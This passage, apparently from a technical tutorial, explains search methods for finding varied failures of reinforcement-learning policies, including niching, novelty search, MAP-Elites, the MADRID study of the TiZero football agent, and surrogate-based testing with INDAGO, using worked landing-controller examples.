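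Suppose eight scenarios are at the top of A, two are at the top of B, and the radius is 0.2. Each scenario at A then has a shared severity of 1.0/8 = 0.125, and each one at B has 0.9/2 = 0.45. If the search picks parents in proportion to these values, about five of the next ten scenarios will come from each peak. With the original severities, fewer than two of the ten would come from B, and its share would shrink further in each generation.

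The shift stops when every scenario has the same shared severity, which happens when the number of scenarios on each peak is proportional to the peak's height. For ten scenarios over the three peaks, that means about 4, 3.6 and 2.4, with each scenario at a shared severity of 0.25. In practice the numbers fluctuate around these values, and a population of ten can easily lose all its scenarios on C by chance. Sharing also can't send scenarios to a peak that the search has never reached.

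The radius matters a great deal. The table compares the shared severities for two radii, with one scenario at the top of C added to the eight at A and two at B.

| Radius | Each of eight at A | Each of two at B | The one at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.450 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.089 |

A radius of 2 covers the whole map, so scenarios on different peaks count as neighbours. The only scenario at C then has the lowest value and is removed first. A radius of 0.01 is too small. One scenario at the top of A and seven in a ring of radius 0.02 around it are too far apart to count as neighbours, so each keeps a severity of at least 0.92. No scenario on B can reach that severity, so the search behaves like the plain optimiser again.

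Even a sensible radius can push scenarios off a peak when the population is large. With 20 scenarios, eight settle at the top of A, each with a shared severity of 0.125. A lone scenario 0.2 down the slope has no neighbours, so it keeps its full severity of 0.2 even though the policy passes there. Selection therefore favours this passing scenario over each of the eight failures. Testers can correct for this by finishing with an ordinary climb from each scenario.

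Often no single radius is right because, as Hagg and colleagues point out, the clusters in one landscape can vary in size. In *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization*, Wong (2015) compared methods for finding many good settings for an optical instrument within 10,000 evaluations. Two versions of sharing with a radius of 1,000 found no peaks in any of 50 runs. This was probably due more to the radius than to sharing itself, because Wong counted peaks as separate if they were more than 0.1 apart, a ten-thousandth of the radius. Crowding, the next method below, found 42 peaks on average in Thomsen's version, which uses an optimiser called differential evolution. The optimiser also made a large difference, since crowding with a genetic algorithm found only about nine peaks.

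### Crowding, clearing and speciation

Crowding, which De Jong introduced in 1975, needs no radius. For each new scenario, the search draws a few members of the population at random and picks the one most similar to it. If the new scenario is more severe, it replaces that member. A new scenario on B with severity 0.8 can therefore replace a neighbour with severity 0.7, even if every scenario on A scores above 0.9.

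If the search draws too few members, it can compare scenarios from different peaks. Suppose ten scenarios sit at the top of A, ten at the top of B, and the search draws three. About one time in ten, all three come from B. A new scenario at the top of A then replaces one of them, but a new scenario from B can never replace one at the top of A, so B gradually loses its scenarios. Comparing each new scenario with the whole population prevents this, and the extra distance calculations hardly matter if one simulator run lasts tens of seconds.

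An even simpler version, from 1970, compares each new scenario only with its parent. It needs no measure of distance, which could be useful when scenarios are text or programs. All versions of crowding preserve the peaks the search has reached but do little to find others. When a search of the landing map starts with 20 random scenarios, there is a 27% chance that none of them lies on the slope of C.

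Clearing, which Alain Pétrowski introduced in 1996, gives the whole reward of a niche to its best member. The search sorts the population by severity, keeps the first scenario's score, and sets the score of every other scenario within the radius to zero. It then repeats this with the next scenario that still has its score. A milder version keeps the scores of the best few in each niche. With eight scenarios at A and two at B, one at A keeps its 1.0, one at B keeps its 0.9, and the other eight get zero. Moving down the slope no longer gives a scenario an advantage, because a lone scenario with a severity of 0.2 now competes with one that has kept its full 1.0. Like sharing, clearing needs a radius.

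Speciation divides the population into groups and protects the best member of each. Wong describes a version called species conservation, which works as follows in each generation:

1. Sort the population by severity and make the most severe scenario the first seed.
2. Go down the list. A scenario within the species distance of an existing seed belongs to that seed's species, and any other scenario becomes a new seed.
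3. Save the seeds, then select, combine and mutate scenarios as usual.
4. Copy each seed back in place of the least severe member of its species. If the species has died out, the seed replaces the least severe scenario in the whole population that is not itself a restored seed.

The leader-follower clustering that Shelar and Desell used for prompts forms species similarly. On the landing map, the method always keeps the best scenario on C once the search has found it. But about 12 of the first 20 scenarios have a severity of zero, and those that lie far from every other seed become seeds too. They take up places that the search could use on the slopes, so it makes sense to require a minimum severity for a seed.

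### Subpopulations that repel one another

An evolution strategy draws new scenarios from a normal distribution and moves its centre towards the most severe ones. Better versions also adapt the distribution's width and shape to the slope. A single evolution strategy climbs one peak. In 2017, Ahrari, Deb and Preuss published RS-CMSA, which runs several strategies at once and keeps them away from each other and from peaks it has already found.

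A later version, RS-CMSA-ESII, runs one subpopulation at a time. Chauhan (2026), in *S-CARD-CMSA*, describes its steps:

1. Start a subpopulation and let it climb. Reject any new scenario that falls inside a taboo region around a known peak, before spending a run on it.
2. When the climb ends, compare its best scenario with the archive of known peaks.
3. If it is a new peak, add it to the archive. If it belongs to a known peak, the method may enlarge that peak's taboo region so that later climbs are less likely to return.
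4. If the climb leads nowhere useful, the method may adjust the taboo regions so that they don't block too much of the map.

Ordinary restarts spend most of their runs on the easy peaks, whereas this method finds those peaks first and then excludes them from the search. The tester doesn't have to guess one radius for the whole search space, because each taboo region grows as the search keeps returning to it. The regions take their shape from the current subpopulation's distribution, so they can be long and narrow where the peak is. But a taboo region can grow over a smaller peak next to it, and the search then rejects every scenario there.

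### Telling one peak from two

Step 2 requires a way to decide whether two scenarios are on the same peak, and distance alone can't settle that. The hill-valley test, which Ursem introduced in 1999, looks at what lies between them. The search runs the policy on a few evenly spaced scenarios along the straight line from one to the other. If any of them is less severe than both ends, the two scenarios count as separate peaks. (The name comes from minimisation, where the peaks are valleys and a hill divides them.)

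For example, the tops of A and B have severities of 1.0 and 0.9, with five test points between them. The first point is 0.085 from A and has a severity of 0.66, which is below both ends, so the test stops after one run and counts two peaks. The scenarios (0.15, 0.8) and (0.25, 0.8) lie on either side of the top of A, and both have a severity of 0.8. The five points between them have severities of 0.87, 0.93, 1.0, 0.93 and 0.87. None is below 0.8, so the test counts one peak after running all five.

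Noise can make the test split one peak into two. Suppose the policy crashes in 90% of runs at both ends and at all five points between them, and severity is judged from a single run at each point. If both end runs crashed, the chance that at least one of the five points passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the test will then report two peaks. With ten points the chance rises to 65%, so checking more points makes this error more likely. Averaging several runs at each point reduces the error but multiplies the number of runs needed.

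On a plateau, the result can depend on how the code handles ties. *Real-Valued Evolutionary Multi-Modal Optimization driven by Hill-Valley Clustering* (Maree, Alderliesten and colleagues, 2018) gives a version that separates two ends only if a test point is strictly worse than both. The version of de Nobel and colleagues also separates two equal ends if a test point is no better than they are. If every failure scores 1, the first version merges all failures within a connected failing region, and the second separates every pair of them.

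When there are many parameters, a few test points are too far apart to check the line between two scenarios reliably. Maree and colleagues divide the distance between the two scenarios by the average spacing of all the scenarios, round down, and add one to get the number of test points. With 16 scenarios per parameter, two random scenarios typically get three test points whether there are 2 parameters or 20. But if every parameter runs from 0 to 1, the gaps between those points are about 0.13 with 2 parameters and 0.45 with 20, and the test can easily miss a narrow dip in the larger gap. The test is also less reliable when a peak is curved, because a straight line between two scenarios on the peak may leave it and come back. Ursem tried the test only on noise-free problems with two parameters. On a problem with 20, Maree and colleagues saw RS-CMSA discard a peak it had already found, in the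 clean-up step that relies on this test.

Nearest-better clustering separates peaks without any extra runs. It links each scenario to the nearest more severe one. On a slope, that neighbour is close by, but the scenario at the top of a peak is more severe than everything around it, so its link is longer and leads to another peak. Cutting the unusually long links leaves one group per peak.

Suppose the landing map has seven scenarios, three on A, two on B and two on C, including the three tops. Four of the six links join a scenario to the top of its own peak and are between 0.05 and 0.08 long. The other two link the top of B to A, with a length of 0.51, and the top of C to B, with a length of 0.54. Cutting every link longer than twice the average length (0.43 here) leaves three groups. With few scenarios and many parameters, however, the distances between neighbours vary so much by chance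 that long links are hard to recognise.

Maree and colleagues combine the two ideas in a method called HillVallEA, which uses the hill-valley test, rather than length, to judge the links between a scenario and its nearest better neighbours. Clustering used only 7% of the evaluations on average, although it used 36% on one problem with 36 peaks.

### The peak ratio and recent results

Researchers compare these methods on mathematical functions with known peaks. The usual measure is the peak ratio, the number of peaks found divided by the number that exist. A search that finds A and B but misses C has a peak ratio of 2/3. A tester can't calculate the peak ratio for a real policy, because nobody knows how many peaks there are.

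The peak ratio also ignores duplicates, so a 2026 competition at CEC, an annual conference on evolutionary computation, scores methods on precision as well. Under the rules Chauhan sets out, precision is the peak ratio times the number of true peaks, divided by the number of solutions reported. The final score is the average of the peak ratio and the F1-score, which is 2 × precision × peak ratio / (precision + peak ratio). If the three landing peaks are the targets, reporting one scenario from A and one from B scores 0.73, while reporting 1,000 scenarios from A scores 0.17.

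Before that, the standard benchmark was a set of 20 functions from 2013, with 1 to 20 parameters and up to 216 peaks. On this set, Maree and colleagues reported average peak ratios of 0.856 for RS-CMSA, 0.847 for the best version of HillVallEA and 0.810 for NEA2+, which uses nearest-better clustering. Functions with many parameters are harder than these averages suggest. On the function with 20 parameters and eight peaks, RS-CMSA found 47% of the peaks and HillVallEA 32%, with 400,000 evaluations each. At ten seconds per run, 400,000 evaluations would take one simulator 46 days. Even with a billion evaluations per function, neither method found every peak on every function.

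The latest results suggest slow progress. *Mapping the Fitness Landscape* (Xiang and Yan, 2026) describes a method that links each scenario to its ten nearest neighbours and works down from the most severe. When two groups meet, the method merges them unless both tops rise above the meeting point by at least a threshold. This lets it ignore small dips caused by noise, which the plain hill-valley test can't do. Its average peak ratio was 0.862 on the 2013 functions, but it scored 0.487 on the function with 20 parameters. When Xiang and Yan replaced this grouping step with niching by distance, the average fell to 0.805. They didn't compare the method with RS-CMSA or HillVallEA, and they accepted a peak at a looser tolerance than Maree and colleagues did, so the small lead over RS-CMSA's 0.856 may not be real. The method also adjusts its threshold to keep the number of groups near a target,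 by default about the square root of the population size. That may help the search, but it means the number of groups isn't evidence of how many failure modes a policy has.

Chauhan left the search of RS-CMSA-ESII unchanged and looked for peaks it had visited but not reported. The new method keeps the best scenario from every restart and reports those that are nearly as good as the best overall and not too close to another reported one. In 320 runs on functions with 10 and 20 parameters, the peak ratio rose from 0.512 to 0.559, precision fell from 0.993 to 0.871, and the combined score rose from 0.576 to 0.605. Chauhan chose the reporting rule using these same runs, so the gain may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. Chauhan also tried four versions of starting new climbs as far as possible from known solutions, and all four slightly lowered the average score. Chauhan concludes that the main difficulty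 is still discovering new peaks within a limited budget.

These benchmarks also differ from policy testing because they count only the highest peaks, which are all equally high, and HillVallEA discards anything lower. Applied unchanged to the landing controller, it would report A and discard B and C. A tester would instead have to keep every peak above the oracle's threshold, which can use up much of the search budget. When Maree and colleagues put lower peaks back into the population at each restart so that the search would not climb them again, the average peak ratio fell from 0.847 to 0.811 because the search used its budget clustering them repeatedly.

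### Peaks and failure modes

Several peaks can represent the same failure mode, so even a search that found every peak would not give the tester a list of distinct failures. Suppose a driving policy brakes too late when another car cuts in, and each scenario lists the positions of five identical cars. Swapping two cars in the list changes the parameters but not the traffic, so the same dangerous situation can appear in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 places, and a niching method may report 120 peaks. Hagg and colleagues call this neutrality, and recommend comparing the solutions themselves instead of their parameters. Listing the cars in a fixed order would remove these duplicates. But if the policy brakes too late in rain and at dusk for the same reason, and the conditions in between are safe, that one failure would still produce separate peaks.

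One peak can also contain two failure modes. On the slope of A, the craft hits the pad too fast in some scenarios and tilts and lands beside it in others, with no dip in severity between them. A larger peak can also completely cover the peak of a second fault. Suppose a faulty sensor alone would produce a peak of height 0.7, with the same slope as the others, 0.05 from the top of A. Late braking already causes a severity of 0.8 there, so the sensor fault has no visible peak, and niching can't find it until developers fix the braking. Testers should therefore repeat the search after each repair.

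Niching is still a reasonable first choice for a policy with a few numerical parameters and a smooth severity score, since it needs no description of behaviour. A football scenario has 42 numbers, and the benchmark results give little reason to expect niching to find most of the peaks in that case. To separate failures that share a peak, or to recognise that many peaks show the same failure, the search has to compare what happened during the runs, as novelty search and MAP-Elites do.

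## Searching for different behaviours with novelty search and MAP-Elites

Novelty search and MAP-Elites leave the policy unchanged and vary the scenario. After each run, the search records a descriptor of what the policy did and uses it to decide which scenarios to keep and mutate. For the landing controller, let the descriptor be two numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1: where the craft first touches the ground and its vertical speed at that moment.

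A descriptor can be measured only after the run, so the search can't set it directly the way it sets a scenario's wind and speed. If no run has yet touched down hard on the far left, the search can only mutate scenarios whose runs came close to that and check where the new runs end up.

### Novelty search

Novelty search ignores severity. It scores a scenario by how much its run differs from other runs:

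novelty(*x*) = [*d*(*b*(*x*), *b*₁) + ⋯ + *d*(*b*(*x*), *b*ₖ)] / *k*.

Here *b*(*x*) is the descriptor of the run, *d* is ordinary distance, and *b*₁ to *b*ₖ are the *k* nearest descriptors among the other members of the population and an archive of earlier runs. The search works as follows:

1. Run the policy on a population of random scenarios and record the descriptors.
2. Calculate the novelty of each scenario.
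3. Add the scenarios whose novelty exceeds a threshold to the archive.
4. Mutate the most novel scenarios, run the policy on the results, and return to step 2.

Suppose *k* is 3 and the archive holds four runs. Three landed gently near the middle, at (0.50, 0.10), (0.52, 0.12) and (0.48, 0.11), and one hit the ground hard on the right, at (0.90, 0.80). A new gentle landing at (0.50, 0.13) has a novelty of 0.03, while a new hard landing at (0.80, 0.60) has a novelty of 0.45, so the search will mutate the hard one. As the archive fills up with hard landings on the right, their novelty falls and the search moves elsewhere.

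RL-VS, an online course on reinforcement learning, illustrates this with a robot that has to walk. Falling over is easy, but once the archive contains all the ways of falling, the search has to produce something harder, such as walking. With a well-trained policy, the search may find successes first and failures later, because success is easier.

However, a safe landing in a new place scores as high as a crash there. If a policy can succeed in many different ways, most of the search's runs may be successes. The tester has to record the oracle's verdict for each run and pick out the failures afterwards.

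### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced MAP-Elites in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It divides the descriptor space into cells and keeps one scenario per cell, the most severe one found there, called the elite. For a fixed policy, the steps are:

1. Start with an empty grid. Run the policy on a number of random scenarios and place each in the cell that matches its descriptor.
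2. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its scenario and mutate the copy.
3. Run the policy on the copy and record its severity and descriptor.
4. Find the cell that matches the new descriptor. If the cell is empty, or if its occupant is less severe, put the new scenario there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

This loop is almost the same as the plain optimiser's in the landing example, except that a new scenario can only replace one whose run ended the same way.

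The table follows four runs on a 5 × 5 grid, where each cell covers 0.2 in both position and speed.

| Run | Position | Speed | Severity | Column, row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 3, 4 | Enters an empty cell |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 3, 4 | Replaces run 1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 5, 2 | Enters an empty cell |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 3, 4 | Discarded |

Run 3 stays although it is less severe than the discarded run 4. The search picks occupied cells with equal probability, so about half of the next copies will come from run 3. Run 3 isn't a failure, since the oracle in this example requires a severity of 0.5, but an unusual near miss may be a few mutations away from a failure of the same kind. *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (2024) calls such intermediate solutions stepping stones.

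This rule can discard a failure mode along with a run. If the craft braked late in run 2 and swung from side to side in run 4, the archive has kept only one of the two failure modes.

### Coverage and QD-score

Researchers usually summarise an archive by its coverage and its quality-diversity (QD) score. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a scenario, here 2 of 25, or 8%. The QD-score is the sum of the severities in the archive, here 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. It rises when the search fills a new cell or finds a more severe scenario for one already filled.

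Neither coverage nor QD-score measures how many failures were found. Thirteen safe landings in 13 different cells, each with a severity of 0.1, would also give a QD-score of 1.3 and would raise coverage to 52%. So it is worth counting the cells whose occupant fails, and the original example has only one.

Both numbers also depend on the grid. On a 50 × 50 grid, the same four runs fall into four different cells, so coverage is 4 of 2,500 and the QD-score more than doubles to 2.8. Full coverage may also be impossible, because the craft may be unable to reach the far edge of the map at low speed. Coverage and QD-score are therefore useful for comparing two searches on the same grid and task, but a single value of either is hard to interpret.

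If severity can be negative, filling an empty cell can lower the QD-score. Testers avoid this by subtracting the lowest possible severity from every value. Samvelyan and colleagues used an offset of −2 because their regret estimates can range from −2 to 2. An occupied cell with zero regret then adds 2 to the score, so a high QD-score can come mostly from filling cells.

### Voronoi cells and adaptive mutation

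According to *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume*, algorithms in this family differ mainly in how they define niches and how they choose the parents of new candidates. A regular grid becomes impractical when the descriptor is long. With five divisions per number, a descriptor of two numbers gives 25 cells and a descriptor of ten gives almost 10 million, so nearly every run would get its own cell.

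A Voronoi partition fixes the number of cells instead. The tester spreads, say, 1,000 points evenly over the descriptor space, and each cell consists of the descriptors closer to its point than to any other. The archive then has 1,000 cells whether the descriptor has two numbers or twenty. With twenty numbers, each cell covers a wide range of behaviour, so failures that differ more will compete for the same cell. The cells are also harder to interpret than grid cells, which have plain meanings such as "touched down on the right at low speed".

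CMA-ME changes how MAP-Elites produces new scenarios by sampling them with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts its sampling distribution as the search progresses. It ranks scenarios that filled an empty cell first, then those that improved on a cell's occupant, and moves the distribution towards the highest-ranked scenarios rather than the most severe. If raising wind and speed together keeps filling new cells, the distribution stretches in that direction. When a batch adds nothing to the archive, the search restarts from a randomly chosen elite. CMA-ME requires numerical parameters, so it doesn't directly apply to a list of obstacle types or a prompt.

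CMA-ME can leave a severe region too early. Once a cell has an occupant with severity 0.9, another scenario with severity 0.9 counts as no improvement at all. A successor called CMA-MAE gives each cell a threshold *t* that rises slowly. When a scenario with severity *f* beats the threshold, the new threshold is

(1 − *α*)*t* + *αf*.

With *α* = 0.1 and a starting threshold of zero, the first scenario of severity 0.9 raises the threshold to only 0.09. The next scenario of the same severity still counts as an improvement of 0.81, so the search stays in the region for longer. At *α* = 1 the method behaves like CMA-ME, and at *α* = 0 it behaves like an ordinary evolution strategy that maximises only severity.

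### A comparison on three policies

Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and MDPFuzz in tests of three policies. MDPFuzz mutates scenarios and keeps those that lead to unusual sequences of states, as judged by a statistical model of earlier sequences.

| Task | Scenario | Failure | Descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Initial force on the craft, two numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 | The craft crashes or leaves the visible area | Horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground |
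| Bipedal Walker | 15 stretches of ground, each flat or with a pit, steps or a stump | The robot's body hits the ground | Average position relative to the goal and average angle of the body |
| Taxi | Positions of taxi and passenger, and the destination, on an 18 × 13 map | A collision or an illegal action, such as dropping off a passenger who isn't on board | Number of actions before the pick-up, and from there to the drop-off |

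Mazouni and colleagues measured severity by how low the total reward was. They used publicly available policies for the lander and the walker and trained the taxi policy themselves. They fixed all randomness in the simulators, so each scenario always produced the same run.

Every method had 5,000 runs per task, and they repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. MAP-Elites and MDPFuzz spent the first 1,000 runs on random scenarios. Novelty search used a population of 100 for 50 generations and measured novelty by the three nearest neighbours. To compare behaviour, Mazouni and colleagues sorted the runs of all four methods into the same 50 × 50 grid. The results below are relative to random testing. "Cells reached" counts all runs, and "failing cells" counts only cells with at least one failure. (They call each failing scenario a fault, but in the terms used here it is a failure.)

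| Measure | Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about equal |
| Failures | Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Failures | Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |
| Cells reached | Lunar Lander | +14% | up to +20% | about equal |
| Cells reached | Bipedal Walker | about +8% | about equal | about equal |
| Cells reached | Taxi | +7% | about equal | about equal |
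| Failing cells | Lunar Lander | +189% | +138% | about equal |
| Failing cells | Bipedal Walker | about equal | about equal | about equal |
| Failing cells | Taxi | about equal | about equal | about equal |

MAP-Elites was the only method that found more failures than random testing on all three tasks. Novelty search did best on the walker, but its results varied a lot between seeds, which Mazouni and colleagues attribute to its dependence on the first population. On Taxi, novelty search did worse than random testing, possibly because a long trip counts as novel whether or not the policy makes a mistake, so the search could collect many unusual successes.

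The evidence for more varied failures is weaker because it comes from one task. On the walker, novelty search found 56% more failures than random testing, but they occupied no more cells, so the additional failures seem to have repeated known behaviour. On the lander, both searches found many more failing cells, but much of this gain may reflect the larger number of failures. MAP-Elites found up to three times as many failures, and a grid of 2,500 cells is so fine that even similar failures may rarely share a cell. The 189% increase in failing cells may therefore be weaker evidence of variety than it would be on a coarser grid, where extra failures would increasingly fall into cells that already contain one.

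### More varied behaviour, more similar endings

Mazouni and colleagues also measured variety without the grid, by calculating the average distance from each run's final state to the three nearest final states of other runs. This gave the opposite result on the lander, where the final states of the failures that MAP-Elites and novelty search found were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing.

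Their explanation is that the descriptor covers the run only up to the first contact with the ground. Craft that land away from the pad still have to reach it, and they may touch down at many different places and speeds but then hit the same edge of the landscape. The archive records these as different behaviours, although a tester who looked only at how the runs ended would see one kind of failure. MDPFuzz showed the opposite pattern, with failures that began with similar landings but ended about 10% farther apart than those from random testing.

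A 30% drop in the average distance to the nearest neighbours could also arise simply because MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures as random testing. This distance shrinks when there are more points, even if they cover the same area just as evenly. With three times as many points, it falls by 42% on a flat surface and by 31% in three dimensions. A fairer comparison would use equally large samples of failures from each method.

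This problem doesn't affect comparisons over all runs, because every method had 5,000. Compared with random testing, novelty search spread the walker's final states about 7.5% more widely, and MDPFuzz spread the taxi's final states about 40% more widely. MDPFuzz found the fewest failures on Taxi, but its runs ended in the most varied states. The grid of pick-up and drop-off times didn't show this variety.

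### The choice of behaviour space

For the walker, Mazouni and colleagues repeated the experiment with four behaviour spaces, each defined by a different pair of descriptors. The descriptors included position, body angle, the force at the joints, the angle and speed of the hips, and how often both feet were off the ground.

MAP-Elites beat random testing with all four, finding 11.5% to 30% more failures. Novelty search ranged from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. The difference makes sense because novelty search uses only the descriptor to guide its search, while MAP-Elites also uses severity. If the descriptor has little to do with failing, novelty search explores in a useless direction, but MAP-Elites still moves towards more severe runs within each cell.

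None of the four spaces clearly increased the number of failing cells. A tester can't know beforehand which pair will work, and trying several multiplies the testing required. Mazouni and colleagues recommend methods that balance severity and diversity, which seems right for a first search. Novelty search may be worth trying, preferably with several seeds, when the severity score is known to be misleading.

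### How strong the baselines were

MDPFuzz was a fairly weak baseline. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues later compared it with a version that lacks its model of unusual state sequences. The simpler version did better in most cases, so the model, which is meant to steer MDPFuzz towards new behaviour, doesn't seem to help it find failures. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) adds that most of the crashes MDPFuzz finds are similar.

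Random testing is the more informative baseline, and MAP-Elites doesn't always beat it. Lin and colleagues tested policies that fail in fewer than 0.5% of random scenarios. Besides the cart and the valley car, they used a lunar lander and a humanoid robot whose scenarios are small changes to 47 starting values. MAP-Elites needed an average of 566.9 runs to find a first failure of the lander, while random testing needed 532.8. For the humanoid, the averages were 1,789.3 and 1,261.3. The number of runs before a first failure varies so much that, with 20 repetitions, both gaps could easily be due to chance, but these two results show no sign of an advantage for MAP-Elites.

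The two lander results are compatible. Mazouni and colleagues counted all failures in 5,000 runs, while Lin and colleagues measured the time to the first failure. MAP-Elites begins with random scenarios, so during that phase it is the same as random testing. If Lin and colleagues also used 1,000 of them, the grid usually would not have affected their result, because at their lander's failure rate of 0.164% there is an 81% chance that 1,000 random runs include a failure. The policies and the range of starting forces also differed. MAP-Elites probably helps once there are some failures to mutate, but for a policy that almost never fails, finding the first one may take most of the available runs.

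### Tests with random outcomes

Mazouni and colleagues fixed the randomness, so each scenario had one behaviour and one verdict. In most real tasks, the outcome of a scenario can vary between runs. If the wind gusts at random, the same scenario might end in a safe landing in seven runs out of ten, a hard landing in two and a drift off the pad in one. The scenario then belongs in three cells, and which one it enters depends on chance. Testing with a single fixed seed also misses every failure that occurs only with other seeds.

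The follow-up study, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, 2026), extends the method to scenarios that the policy runs several times with different random outcomes. It also uses these repeated runs to define a generic behaviour space, which needs no knowledge of the task. This is possible in principle because repeated runs of any scenario yield quantities such as a failure rate and a spread of rewards, whereas touchdown speed exists only for a lander.

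The experiments again use two quality-diversity algorithms, three environments and an established testing tool, and they examine how much the results depend on the behaviour space and the number of executions. Mazouni and colleagues conclude that quality-diversity search finds more diverse failures without significantly reducing how many it finds, and that generic behaviours can replace hand-made ones. This is more modest than the 2024 conclusion that the search increased both the diversity and the number of failures.

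Repeated executions use the same budget as new scenarios, so with ten executions per scenario, 5,000 runs cover only 500 scenarios. With one or two, the archive fills up with scenarios that scored high once by chance, because an elite keeps its place until another scenario scores higher. Elites therefore need to be re-evaluated to correct their scores.

A generic behaviour space would remove the hardest decision in setting up the search, but may be harder to interpret. A developer learns less from "fails in 30% of runs with widely varying rewards" than from "touches down too fast on the right". *Diversity Through Occupancy Measure* (2025) proposes another generic descriptor for MAP-Elites, representing a run as a distribution over the states it visits. The paper is about finding varied controllers, so it is still unclear whether the descriptor separates failures well.

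### MADRID and the football team

The most elaborate of these searches is MADRID, which Samvelyan and colleagues used to find situations where TiZero plays football badly. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and had beaten earlier programs by a wide margin. It controls ten players who act separately, while the game controls the goalkeepers.

Play lasts at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. MADRID follows the MAP-Elites steps above, measures severity by estimated regret, and keeps a separate grid of 160 ball positions for each of the 51 stand-ins. It starts from random positions and mutates them by shifting the players and the ball by small random amounts. In the experiments, CMA-ME generated the new positions, and each search ran for 5,000 iterations with three random seeds.

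Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler methods. One tried random positions without an archive, and its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero is the better player in most random situations. The other kept the same archive as MADRID but filled it only with new random positions instead of mutating old ones. It did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind. The second comparison is the useful one, because any archive that keeps the worst of many results will have a higher average regret than the full set of results. It shows that mutating bad positions leads to worse ones. None of the methods was a plain optimiser without a grid, so the experiment doesn't show whether the grid helped.

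In about 90% of the positions in MADRID's final archives, the stand-in did better than TiZero, and in about 70% it scored against TiZero within the 128 steps. Most of the others ended without a goal. Later training versions of TiZero exposed larger regret than earlier ones, and the game's built-in bots did about as well as versions from the middle of training. Regret was highest where the ball started near the goal the stand-in was attacking. The highest regret in one archive was 1.75, in a position where the stand-in usually scored and TiZero, playing against itself, usually conceded.

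Unlike the searches of Mazouni and colleagues, MADRID defines its cells by part of the scenario, the position of the ball, rather than by what TiZero does. Any random scenario fills a cell, so high coverage is easy to reach and shows only that the search looked everywhere on the pitch. In this respect MADRID is closer to niching with 160 fixed niches than to a search for different behaviours. The cells do let a tester look for failures in a particular area of the pitch.

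People identified the kinds of failure by watching the positions with the highest regret, and they described 11 examples. Besides the offside errors and own goals, TiZero shot from narrow angles, failed to pass to better-placed teammates and hesitated in front of goal. In some positions the player with the ball ran back and forth without purpose, and in others the whole team ran back to defend while a lone attacker had the ball near the opponent's goal. This list is more useful to a developer than the 8,160 places in the archive, but it depends on what the viewers noticed, and some of the entries may overlap. For instance, Samvelyan and colleagues attribute both missed shots and weak defence against slow opponents to TiZero's players sprinting all the time, so retraining the team to slow down might remove two of the 11 failures.

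A search of 5,000 iterations took about 8.5 days on one GPU and ten CPUs. Samvelyan and colleagues used three seeds for each of the 51 stand-ins, so if every search took that long, MADRID alone needed about 1,300 GPU-days. Most testers don't have that much computing time available, even for a simulator in which each run covers only the opening moments of a match.

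## Using surrogates, trained generators and trained opponents

MAP-Elites runs the policy on every scenario it tries, which is why MADRID needed so much computing time. A tester who can run the policy only 50 times has to choose the scenarios well. One way is to train a model that predicts, with little computation, which scenarios will make the policy fail. Another is to train a generator that produces unusual or severe scenarios directly. Some failures occur only when an opponent responds to what the policy does. A scenario fixed in advance can't produce these, so testers train an opponent to find them.

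### Predicting failures from the training log

A surrogate is a fast model that predicts the outcome of a run. If a run takes 30 seconds, running 3,000 candidate scenarios takes 25 hours. Xu and colleagues scored 3,000 candidates with ten surrogates in about 30 seconds. A tester can then run only the 50 with the highest scores, which takes 25 minutes.

The data for training a surrogate often already exist, because the log from a policy's trial-and-error training records thousands of scenarios and whether the policy failed in each. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents INDAGO, a testing tool that trains a small neural network on this log to estimate how likely the policy is to fail in a given scenario. INDAGO then mutates scenarios in which the policy failed during training to raise this estimate, and tests the real policy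 on the results.

INDAGO searches only for scenarios with a high probability of failure, so its results can cluster around one peak, as the plain optimiser's can. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extends it to INDAGO-Nexus, which has a second objective of making each scenario differ from those the search has already selected. It compares the scenarios themselves because the policy hasn't run yet and there is no behaviour to compare.

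### Pareto dominance and the knee point

With two objectives, usually no single scenario is best. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of scenarios that no other scenario dominates.

Suppose the archive for the landing controller holds one scenario, the top of peak A, and the surrogate has scored five new candidates.

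| Candidate | Wind | Speed | Estimated failure probability | Distance from the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to A | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Top of B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Slope of B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Top of C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Corner of the map | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.13 |

The top of B dominates the slope of B because it is more likely to fail and farther from A. The other four candidates are on the Pareto front. The candidate most likely to fail nearly duplicates a failure already in the archive, and the most distant candidate is almost certainly safe.

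The knee point is the scenario on the front with the best trade-off, where gaining a little on one objective would mean losing a lot on the other. A common way to find it is to scale both objectives from 0 to 1, draw a line between the two ends of the front, and take the point farthest beyond the line. Here the ends are the scenario next to A and the corner. The top of B lies 0.24 beyond the line and the top of C only 0.08, so the search selects B.

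INDAGO-Nexus repeats this for every scenario it adds to the archive:

1. Start with 50 scenarios in which the policy failed during training.
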